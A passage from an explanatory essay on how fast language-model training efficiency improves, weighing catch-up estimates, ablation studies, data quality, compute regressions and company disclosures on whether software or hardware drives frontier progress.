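This measures how little computing a developer needs to match a level that a leading developer has already reached. Followers know the goal is possible, and may know roughly how the leader got there. They can also train on text written by stronger models. A developer trying to reach a new level has none of these advantages, so a 60-fold rate for catching up doesn't mean the leaders' own methods improve 60-fold a year.

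The starting point also matters a great deal. In February 2025 xAI's Grok 3 became the first model in the data to reach a score of 45. About a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level, and it is estimated to have used a fraction of the compute. The line for that level fell 30,000-fold a year because Grok 3 had used an enormous amount of compute, not because anyone had made a great discovery that week. Ho gives a more extreme case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute, which as an annual rate would be 5¹², or 244 million-fold.

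One critic argued that Grok 3 and Meta's largest LLaMA 3.1 model were responsible for the high figures. The critic said their developers had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods, so catching up with them was not comparable to catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. The study's author reran the analysis without either model, and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but still thought the method unreliable because its results varied so much between levels. The critic also expected it to overestimate progress because newer models are better prepared for the tests.

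Their forecasts were close to each other. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025 that took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The author expected somebody to match it a year later with a twentieth of that compute, and the critic expected a thirteenth. So the critic objected mostly to the figure of 60, and much less to the idea that the compute needed to catch up falls more than threefold a year.

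Converted to annual rates, the estimates look like this:

| Study | Fixed level of performance | Fall in compute needed per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on photographs | 1.7-fold | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on photographs | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 10 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined score on 38 tests | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
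| MIRI | Average score on ten tests | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |

The last range is the author's forecast for the following year, with 20-fold as the central guess. The higher rates further down the table are weak evidence that progress has sped up, because the studies measure different things. The 2024 study found no strong sign of a change of pace within its own data. Ho's best guess for recent years is about 10-fold a year, and he puts an 80% chance on the true figure being between 2-fold and 50-fold.

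The rate of improvement makes a large difference within a few years. If a model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today and efficiency improves threefold a year, the same result would take 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP in three years, or about 140 years at full speed on the gaming card in Byrnes's computer. At 60-fold a year, it would take 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or less than a week on the same card. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that if efficiency keeps improving, governments can't control dangerous models for long by monitoring large clusters of chips.

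The rate also affects whether AI could speed up its own development without more hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated this many times with different assumptions. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

### Costs that the count leaves out

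All these studies compare the compute used to train a finished model, which is only part of the compute needed to develop and use it. Hernandez and Brown left out failed experiments and the search for a good design. EfficientNet came from an automated search through many possible networks, so the 44-fold saving doesn't account for the compute used in that search.

Developers can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute. This looks like a 33-fold gain in efficiency if only the small model's training is counted, but someone had to train the larger model first. The 2025 study tried to exclude distilled models for this reason, but companies often don't disclose which of their models are distilled.

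Reinforcement learning and other stages after pretraining leave another gap, because they raise a model's test scores but developers publish little about how much compute these stages use. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on these later stages with a smaller model. A study that counts only pretraining compute but uses the final test scores includes the gains from the later stages and leaves out the compute that produced them. The catch-up study treats this as a minor problem for most of the models it covers, because it estimates that their later training used less than a tenth as much compute as their pretraining.

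Running costs may matter more. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering can score higher without more pretraining, but each answer takes more compute. The catch-up study compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released less than eight months apart. The newer one took about an eleventh of the training compute and scored higher, but it wrote about seven times as much text to answer the test questions. The study estimates that the full set of tests cost around $38 to run, compared with $3.40 for the older model.

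Prices for a fixed level of performance have still fallen quickly. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites a more than 280-fold drop over two years in the price of answering questions as well as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. That is about 17-fold a year, but the figure includes the effect of cheaper hardware and isn't comparable with a saving in training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an analysis that put the gain from algorithms at around threefold a year, after trying to remove the effects of competition and hardware.

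The method also misses whatever first made a new ability possible, because there is no earlier model to compare with. Hernandez and Brown give the example of DQN, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games. They think scaling it up to play Go as well as AlphaGo, which beat a world champion in 2016, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. Nobody tried, so that saving doesn't appear in any of the estimates.

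## Do the savings come from algorithms, data or scale?

If better methods really made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, it should be possible to identify them. Gundlach and colleagues tried to do this by ablation, which means replacing one part of a model with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needs to perform equally well.

The experiments started from a Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, with only 3.6 million weights. A newer activation function gave a 1.17-fold saving, and a newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold saving. Newer schedules for shrinking the weight changes during training made less than 5% difference. The two largest savings, each a little under twofold, came from rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after it, and from Adam, an algorithm that adjusts the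 size of each weight's changes separately.

The savings also overlapped. When the group put four of the old parts back at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, rather than the about 3.4 times predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Swapping parts one at a time therefore makes each new part look more valuable than it was. The group compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't fit it.

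The changes tested in the ablations together accounted for less than a 10-fold gain, and other changes, estimated from published research, added less than another 10-fold. That left a factor of at least 220 unexplained. One of the changes estimated from published research was the mixture-of-experts design, which divides a network into many sub-networks and runs only a few of them on each piece of text. The group credited it with a twofold saving.

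### Curves with different slopes

All of these tests used small models. Gundlach's group trained Transformers and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) of many sizes to see whether some changes save more on larger models. LSTMs were a leading design for language before the Transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM processes text one piece at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, whereas a Transformer can access earlier pieces directly.

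For both designs, the pretraining loss L fell as the compute C rose, along a curve called a power law:

L = 1.9 + A/C^α

The 1.9 is the group's estimate of how unpredictable the text is even for a perfect model. The fitted values were A = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, and A = 86.2 and α = 0.093 for the Transformer. If we plot L − 1.9 against C with both axes logarithmic, each curve becomes a straight line with a slope set by α. The Transformer's line is steeper, so switching from the LSTM to the Transformer saves a larger fraction of compute as scale grows. If the slopes were equal, the switch would save the same fraction at every scale.

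By these formulas, an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP reaches a loss of 5.26. A Transformer reaches the same loss with 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, a saving of about sevenfold. An LSTM trained with 10²³ FLOP would reach 3.04, and a Transformer could match it with 1.55 × 10²⁰, a saving of about 645-fold. Setting the two formulas equal gives the general rule

saving ≈ C^0.28 / 4,200

so the saving nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. The figures are larger still if we start from a Transformer and ask how much compute an LSTM would need to catch up:

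| Training compute | Saving when a Transformer matches an LSTM trained with this much | Extra compute for an LSTM to match a Transformer trained with this much |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 7-fold | 15-fold |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 94-fold | 540-fold |
| 10²³ FLOP | 645-fold | 7,900-fold |

The group found one other change that saves more compute at larger scales. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that model size and the amount of text should grow in about equal proportion. Under the formulas that Gundlach's group used, the old advice for a run of 10²³ FLOP gives a model with about 220 billion weights and 75 billion pieces of text. The corrected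 advice gives 15 billion weights and 1.1 trillion pieces. The correction reduces the compute needed about sevenfold at that scale but only 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, which may be why the mistake went uncorrected for two years.

The version that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 accounts for a 6,930-fold gain by 2023. The two scale-dependent changes contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else together contributed a factor of about 2.6. Better data or many small improvements could fill the remaining gap to 22,000, which is about threefold.

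The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights. Gundlach's group measured a saving of about 6-fold for Transformers trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at around 3 × 10¹⁶, and extrapolated the savings at larger scales. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stopped short of 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the conclusion is about 10²³. An appendix to the group's latest revision uses a central figure of 3,360-fold. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction moves that figure to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860.

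The LSTMs may also have had worse settings. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables units during training, cut one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, and the group accepts that a more thorough search might find further gains. But researchers who compared the two designs on speech recordings in 2021 also found a steeper line for the Transformer.

Scale may matter even more than Gundlach's group allowed, because the group treated the saving from mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, cites two later studies in which the saving grew with compute. One estimated a 7-fold saving at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰ FLOP, so they disagree about its size.

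### Better text

A steeper curve can't explain every saving. At a fixed level of performance, replacing LSTMs with Transformers saves a fixed amount of compute, and only once. But in MIRI's catch-up figures, the compute needed for the same score kept falling between 2023 and 2025, long after developers had switched to Transformers. Something else must have been improving, and the training text is an obvious candidate. Gundlach's group trained all its models on the same collection of web pages, so its experiments couldn't detect the effect of better text.

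Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of algorithms and data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published recipe for building and training a model, and one public dataset. They then trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models by their combined score on ten tests, mostly multiple-choice questions, rather than by loss, because some text is easier to predict than other text.

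Over those six years, newer datasets cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects hardly interacted. Adding them together explained 88% of the variation in scores. If we treat the savings as fully independent, they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, which is slower than most estimates for language models.

The datasets had changed a great deal. The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion pieces of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, makers of public datasets were starting from scrapes of the whole internet and training separate programs to predict which pages would improve a model.

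The 3.7-fold figure is consistent with Gundlach's result because the 2019 recipe was GPT-2, which was already a Transformer. The figure therefore leaves out the switch to the Transformer, which accounts for most of Gundlach's total. Both experiments suggest that, at small scales, changes to the Transformer since 2019 have saved fairly little.

It's less clear that data would still contribute the most to the savings in models as large as the ones companies sell. Patel and Han note that a small model has little capacity, so it matters a lot what developers train it on, while a large one may be able to learn from good pages without being harmed much by bad ones. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large training run would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using a bigger collection of lower average quality. Forethought cites research in which filtering helped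 at small scales but helped less as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all.

The tests were also fairly easy, so we can't tell from these results whether training on better web pages helps as much with a hard proof or a week of programming. A filter that favours clear explanations of facts may be especially helpful for answering quiz questions. Counting compute also misses much of the benefit of newer training recipes. Many of them stop large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, so their main benefit is that they let developers use more compute.

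A dataset is software in that it can be copied from one machine to another, but it isn't quite what McCarthy meant when he said that people didn't know how to program the machines. Some of the improvement comes from paying experts to write examples, and some comes from text generated by larger models. Generating that text takes compute that is usually not counted.

### Byrnes's breakdown

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes divides the progress of language models into five kinds:

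- Improvements to the core learning method, which he thinks have saved less than 10-fold since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction.
- Techniques that let a model handle long texts without running out of memory, which he thinks are important but can't put a number on.
- Optimisations for particular machines, such as storing numbers with fewer digits.
- Better data, including text from stronger models.
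- Changes that efficiency doesn't capture well, such as reinforcement learning and giving models tools.

The optimisations can save a lot, but only up to a limit, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. They are also easy to count twice. Byrnes imagines a company that uses 60% of its chips' rated speed. When it buys more chips, delays in sending data between them lower the figure to 40%, and engineers then work out how to get it back to 60%. They might reasonably call this a 1.5-fold improvement in software, but anyone who also counts the new chips as running at 60% has already included that gain.

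Byrnes suspects that this explains part of an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that better methods improve efficiency about fourfold a year. Over seven years, that would be a 16,000-fold improvement. Byrnes finds this hard to believe because the basic design has been the Transformer throughout. He also says that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it than he does.

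As a check, he looked at nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, a drop of roughly 600-fold. Byrnes suggests that this could be

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning method) × 2.5 (optimisations) × 8 (data) = 600.

The factors are guesses that he chose to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. They give data a larger role than the learning method, as Patel and Han's experiment did, but the difference is much smaller.

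One commenter objected that Gundlach's group had tested only a few inventions, while the Chinese laboratories that publish their methods describe dozens. The study deliberately covers only the years up to 2023, so it leaves out later inventions. The commenter also compared three families of openly documented models on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a short passage. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used roughly a tenth as much compute as two families from 2023 to reach the same scores, even though DeepMind had followed Kaplan's mistaken advice about model size. Nothing in DeepMind's description of Gopher obviously explains the difference.

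Byrnes replied that the data might explain the tenfold difference, since Gopher's training collection had about 20 times as much text from books as the one used for the other two models. But he allowed that DeepMind might also have had better settings or methods it didn't publish. Nobody can trace the difference to a cause, and it is larger than most of the savings that researchers have measured, so we should be cautious about any neat breakdown of the savings, including his.

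### Does a saving on large machines count as software?

Byrnes argues that the estimated halving, every eight months, of the compute needed to reach a given level of performance is mostly an artefact. In one example, developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then invent nothing for seven years, but keep training larger models. The efficiency advantage over an LSTM of the same quality grows with each new model. An analyst who fits a trend to these models will therefore report steady algorithmic progress, although the algorithms haven't changed since 2018.

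Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with projected figures. If developers keep training larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, the saving relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. The saving relative to an ordinary Transformer doesn't grow, because Gundlach and colleagues assume it stays at twofold.

The saving at 10²³ FLOP would not exist without the Transformer, which is certainly software, but most of it would never have appeared without larger machines. One way to separate the effects of software and hardware is to hold compute fixed, as Forethought did with Gundlach's figures for 2017 to 2025. With compute rising as it did in reality, efficiency improved 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. It improved 155-fold when compute was held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, doubling about every 13 months, and most of that gain still came from the single switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

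This weakens the claim that the computers of the 1970s needed only the right program, at least if the right program is anything like a Transformer. A machine running a million instructions per second would take about thirty years to run 10¹⁵ of them. At roughly that scale, the Transformer, the most important invention in modern language modelling, cut the compute needed only sixfold. McCarthy could still be right if some other method works well on very little compute, but the history of language models gives no example of one.

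The source of the savings also affects how well a limit on computing power would work. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its designers assumed that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so they also wanted to restrict research on algorithms. If most of the savings appear only in larger runs, the cap alone would stay effective for longer than they expected. But Patel and Han found savings from better data at 10¹⁹ FLOP, far below the cap, so better datasets could still make it less effective.

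Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for choosing methods by how they scale. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he described how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision had built their own knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but the programs later lost to general methods of search and learning that could use more computation. Sutton blamed researchers' habit of designing for the computers they had when much more powerful ones would soon arrive. His advice amounts to choosing the steeper of the two curves, even if it starts out behind.

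McCarthy drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history of chess. He took Deep Blue's enormous search as a sign that its designers had missed a mechanism that people have. Both can be right, because a wasteful method can win if computation gets cheap enough before anyone finds the efficient one. But software still matters if Sutton is right. The LSTM was a general learning method too, and someone still had to invent the Transformer to get faster improvement with scale.

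Which line is steeper may also depend on the hardware. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't the better idea. An LSTM has to process a text one word at a time, while a Transformer in training can process every position at once, which makes fuller use of a graphics chip. Counting FLOP ignores this advantage, so in practice the LSTM was further behind than Gundlach's figures suggest. Hooker's argument also gives a reason to doubt those figures, because once Transformers were winning, few people had much reason to spend years tuning LSTMs at large scale. Networks that imitate the brain's scattered spikes also suit graphics chips badly, and they have had far less attention than Transformers.

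More compute also makes good methods easier to find. Forethought suggests that if nobody had discovered the Transformer, even a badly built one would stand out today, because at current scales it might still be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, a badly built Transformer could easily have looked no better than a well-tuned LSTM.

The source of the savings matters for whether AI could accelerate its own development without more hardware. Forecasters often divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If this ratio is high enough, their models predict that the acceleration will sustain itself. But if past efficiency grew quickly only because compute was growing too, the ratio is too high for a period of fixed compute.

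In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts this but thinks the error is small. He guesses that AI companies compare each new model with what the previous year's methods would have achieved. In his invented example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the company reports a saving of about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the true saving is 2.5-fold.

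The error is small because compute only tripled between the two models. Even with slopes as different as those of the LSTM and the Transformer, tripling the compute would inflate the saving only about 1.5-fold. The error also doesn't build up from year to year, because once both years' methods use Transformers, the Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM no longer affects the comparison.

That is a good defence of figures that companies calculate this way, but not of estimates like the 22,000-fold one, which compare methods across a decade of rapidly growing compute. Davidson also doesn't know whether companies calculate their figures this way. He wants them to publish the results of training with new methods on the previous year's compute, which would show how much of the saving depends on scale.

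## Has software or computing power driven the strongest models?

Each year's frontier models, the most capable of their time, tend to have both more compute and better methods than the year before, so it takes some arithmetic to divide the credit. Effective compute is physical compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A, and logarithms turn that product into a sum, ln C + ln A. They also suit the way capability grows, since each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount on scales like the one Ho's group built from 38 tests. If compute grows c-fold in a year and efficiency grows a-fold, software's share of the growth is

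ln a / (ln c + ln a)

If the compute behind frontier models grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency improves threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. Software's share of that growth, using natural logarithms, is 1.10 / (1.50 + 1.10), or 42%. At the sixfold rate of efficiency improvement that Ho's group estimated, it is 54%.

| Annual gain in efficiency | Software's share if compute grows 4.5-fold | Software's share if compute grows 2-fold |
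|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 30% | 48% |
| 3-fold | 42% | 61% |
| 6-fold | 54% | 72% |
| 10-fold | 60% | 77% |

Software accounts for more than half of the growth whenever efficiency grows faster than compute. Its share also rises if compute growth slows, even if methods improve no faster than before. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of progress. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, efficiency would have to improve about 9.5-fold a year to account for 60%, and 410-fold to account for 80%. The higher figure is therefore believable only if compute has been growing much more slowly than that.

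These shares don't measure how much progress software or computing power would have produced alone, because some software gains, such as most of the Transformer's, appear only in larger training runs.

### The case for computing power

The best statistical case for compute comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected scores for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They then used a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to fit the formula

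ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log₁₀ C + period + developer + residual

In this equation, y is the model's score, adjusted so that random guessing earns zero, and C is training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which doesn't level off as y approaches 100%. The period term is the same for all models released within the same 9 to 12 months, so it captures methods that spread through the whole field. The developer term captures what one company does better than others, and the residual is what remains for the individual model.

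The fitted β was 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to 69%. The period term rose by 0.69 between the first period and the last. Getting the same rise from compute alone would have taken 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute, which is the estimate of shared algorithmic progress. Converted in the same way, the developer terms imply that DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as a typical small developer, and Microsoft about 61 times. Even among models from the same company and period, the most efficient tenth got at least 41 times as much out of their compute as the least efficient tenth.

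At the frontier, compute grew so much that these differences look small. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, scored 30.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model of the last period, scored 84.6% with about 5,000 times the compute. In log-odds, the score rose by 2.5. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7, and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3. The residuals subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 scored lower than expected for an OpenAI model with that much compute. By this account, compute explains more than the entire improvement. On a mathematics test, shared progress was larger, at 11-fold, but compute was still the main factor at the frontier.

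Methods mattered more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold. The final figure is for Nvidia's Minitron 4B, but that figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model that Nvidia cut down to make it.

### How reliable are the compute figures?

Mertens and colleagues work at a university and declare no funding for the study, so they have no obvious stake in the answer. They have also published their data. Companies keep the compute of their best models secret, so for 16 of the models, including GPT-4.5, the researchers relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they describe as very uncertain.

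For every factor of ten by which an estimate of GPT-4.5's compute is too high, the formula overstates compute's contribution by 0.79 and understates the residual by the same amount. Such an error could explain the residuals' contribution of −1.3, but so could a model that really was inefficient. If the error accounts for all of it, GPT-4.5 used only about 10²⁶ FLOP, and compute explains a little under two thirds of the improvement.

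Errors in many models' compute figures at once would also distort the estimate of shared progress. If every compute figure in the last period were three times too high, the true gain would be about 22-fold, not 7.5-fold. Random errors instead inflate the gains that the formula attributes to methods, because they make compute look less closely related to scores, which lowers β.

The group repeated the analysis without the 16 uncertain estimates. The top model was then DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2% and, by the paper's estimate, used about 80 times Llama 2's compute. Compute contributed 1.5 of the 1.8 increase in log-odds. (The paper gives the increase as 2.5, which doesn't match the scores.) The compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 is probably wrong too, so this may not confirm the original result. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that runs about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights on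 each piece of text. The paper's figure of 10^25.8 FLOP matches a calculation that counts all 671 billion. With only the active weights, the total is about 3.3 × 10^24, close to the figure MIRI used for a later version of the same model. On that count, compute grew only about fourfold from Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V3 and contributed roughly 0.5 of the 1.8.

The sample is also less informative than its size suggests, because most of the 809 models are fine-tuned versions of a much smaller number of base models. Only 61 are larger models from major developers. When the group fitted the formula to those 61 alone, β fell to 0.47, and the published period term implies a roughly 50-fold gain from shared progress. A fit to so few models is uncertain, but these models most resemble the frontier. The estimate that OpenAI's own methods are about ten times as efficient as a small developer's is even less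 certain, since the published standard error is consistent with anything from 0.2 to 550 times.

The regression is good evidence that compute and scores rise together across hundreds of models. It is much weaker evidence for the group's headline figure, that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, because that figure depends on a few models whose compute outsiders don't know well.

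### Anthropic's account

Anthropic's Kaplan (2026) has since written, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He wrote that most of 2026's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The limit includes reinforcement learning, according to an Anthropic clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

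The word "most" means the very strongest models may be exceptions. In a reply to the same post, Vladimir Nesov noted that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. So the outside guess in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* that Mythos used about 10²⁷ FLOP could still be right.

The disclosure also doesn't show how fast compute grew. In early 2025 Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model either, according to a note quoted by Willison (2025). Models released more than a year apart were therefore both below 10²⁶ FLOP, although capabilities rose a great deal between them. The 5,000-fold growth in Mertens's data therefore probably doesn't describe Anthropic. But compute could still have grown ninefold, for example, if one model used 10²⁵ FLOP and a later one used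 9 × 10²⁵.

Anthropic has reasons to present its progress as the result of ideas. It filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and efficient training appeals to investors. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believed it trained more efficiently than its rivals, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. But he also said that disclosing the figure helped competitors, and Anthropic has asked for regulation to start at 10²⁵ FLOP, which he expected to cover more of its own models.

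### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan published a second kind of evidence, Anthropic's pretraining losses, which don't depend on reinforcement learning. He set them beside scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. The figures, from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, include several OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
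| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet fit the same pattern, with almost the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to reason at length before answering.

This is strong evidence that better pretraining did not cause the difference between these models. It is weaker evidence that the gains required no extra hardware, because reinforcement learning also uses compute. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said it had increased the compute for both reinforcement learning and reasoning by another factor of ten. The technique was new software, but OpenAI also needed more compute to get the most out of it.

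The improvement in OpenAI's own loss figures is just as hard to divide between software and computing power. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures in November 2026, mainly to propose that companies agree on limits based on loss. The loss, measured on predicting the company's internal code, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

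Pachocki attributes the steep fall in loss during 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and in smaller part to automation. He doesn't say how much each contributed, and the loss curve can't separate them, since either a bigger training run or a better method would lower the loss. The fall is also hard to convert into effective compute, because nobody knows how unpredictable the code is. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the avoidable error if a perfect model would have a loss of 0.6, but only about a quarter if a perfect model would reach 0.3.

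Both companies point out the limits of the measure. Pachocki says that losses are hard to compare between laboratories, which use different text, and that they don't reflect the gains from reasoning. Kaplan warns that developers could game a limit on loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was.

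### METR inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the most direct attempt to find the cause of recent progress. For 11 weeks, METR's staff studied internal test scores, records of training compute and Anthropic's estimates of its own algorithmic efficiency, and held about 15 interviews. They found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It thought that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had been important in late 2025.

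This finding is about a change in the speed of progress, and training compute may have kept growing and contributing at the same rate as before. Suppose Anthropic's compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year and its efficiency threefold. For capability to rise 1.9 times as fast while compute grew at the same rate, efficiency would have to improve about 31-fold a year, which would raise software's share of progress from 42% to 70%. The starting figures are invented, and the calculation counts everything except training compute as software. But it shows that compute could have been the larger factor before October 2025 and the smaller one afterwards.

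METR warns that the estimate of 1.9 may be too high if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, or because AECI concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check. It could also be too low, since some growth rates had risen again very recently. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. From the public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

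Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It also refused a few requests for data. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the removed details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. That explanation is reasonable, and it suggests the details concern methods, since a competitor would learn little from hearing that Anthropic had bought more chips.

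KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR depends on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models. METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to do this kind of work, but its conclusions were inconvenient for the company, whose chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down.

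Anthropic made a similar claim about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, by Forecasting AI Futures, quotes the company as saying that the advances it could identify in the model came from human research without significant help from AI. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved but again kept the details confidential. The essay suggests that Anthropic may also have increased its training compute.

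### Different models and different years

The findings for compute and for software mostly describe different models, so they conflict less than they seem to. Mertens's data end in March 2025, about seven months before the acceleration METR found begins. Mertens's regression also leaves out reasoning models such as o1, because there were no figures for the compute they use while reasoning. When the group added the ten reasoning models it had excluded, compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

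GPT-4.5 shows how much this choice matters. It is the top model in the regression and the main reason the regression attributes so much to compute. OpenAI had released o1 a few months earlier, and o1 scored higher on Anthropic's index despite a worse pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 was the best result of an approach that reasoning models had already begun to overtake.

Progress on some other measures sped up at around the same time. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links this to reasoning models and a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning. A separate Epoch AI analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found that progress sped up on three of four measures.

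Compute may therefore have been the main driver of the strongest models until about 2024, though probably by a smaller margin than Mertens's figures suggest. Since then, improvements to the stages after pretraining have mattered more. The evidence for this latest period comes largely from Anthropic, which may rely on better methods more than its rivals do.

### Compute outside the main training run

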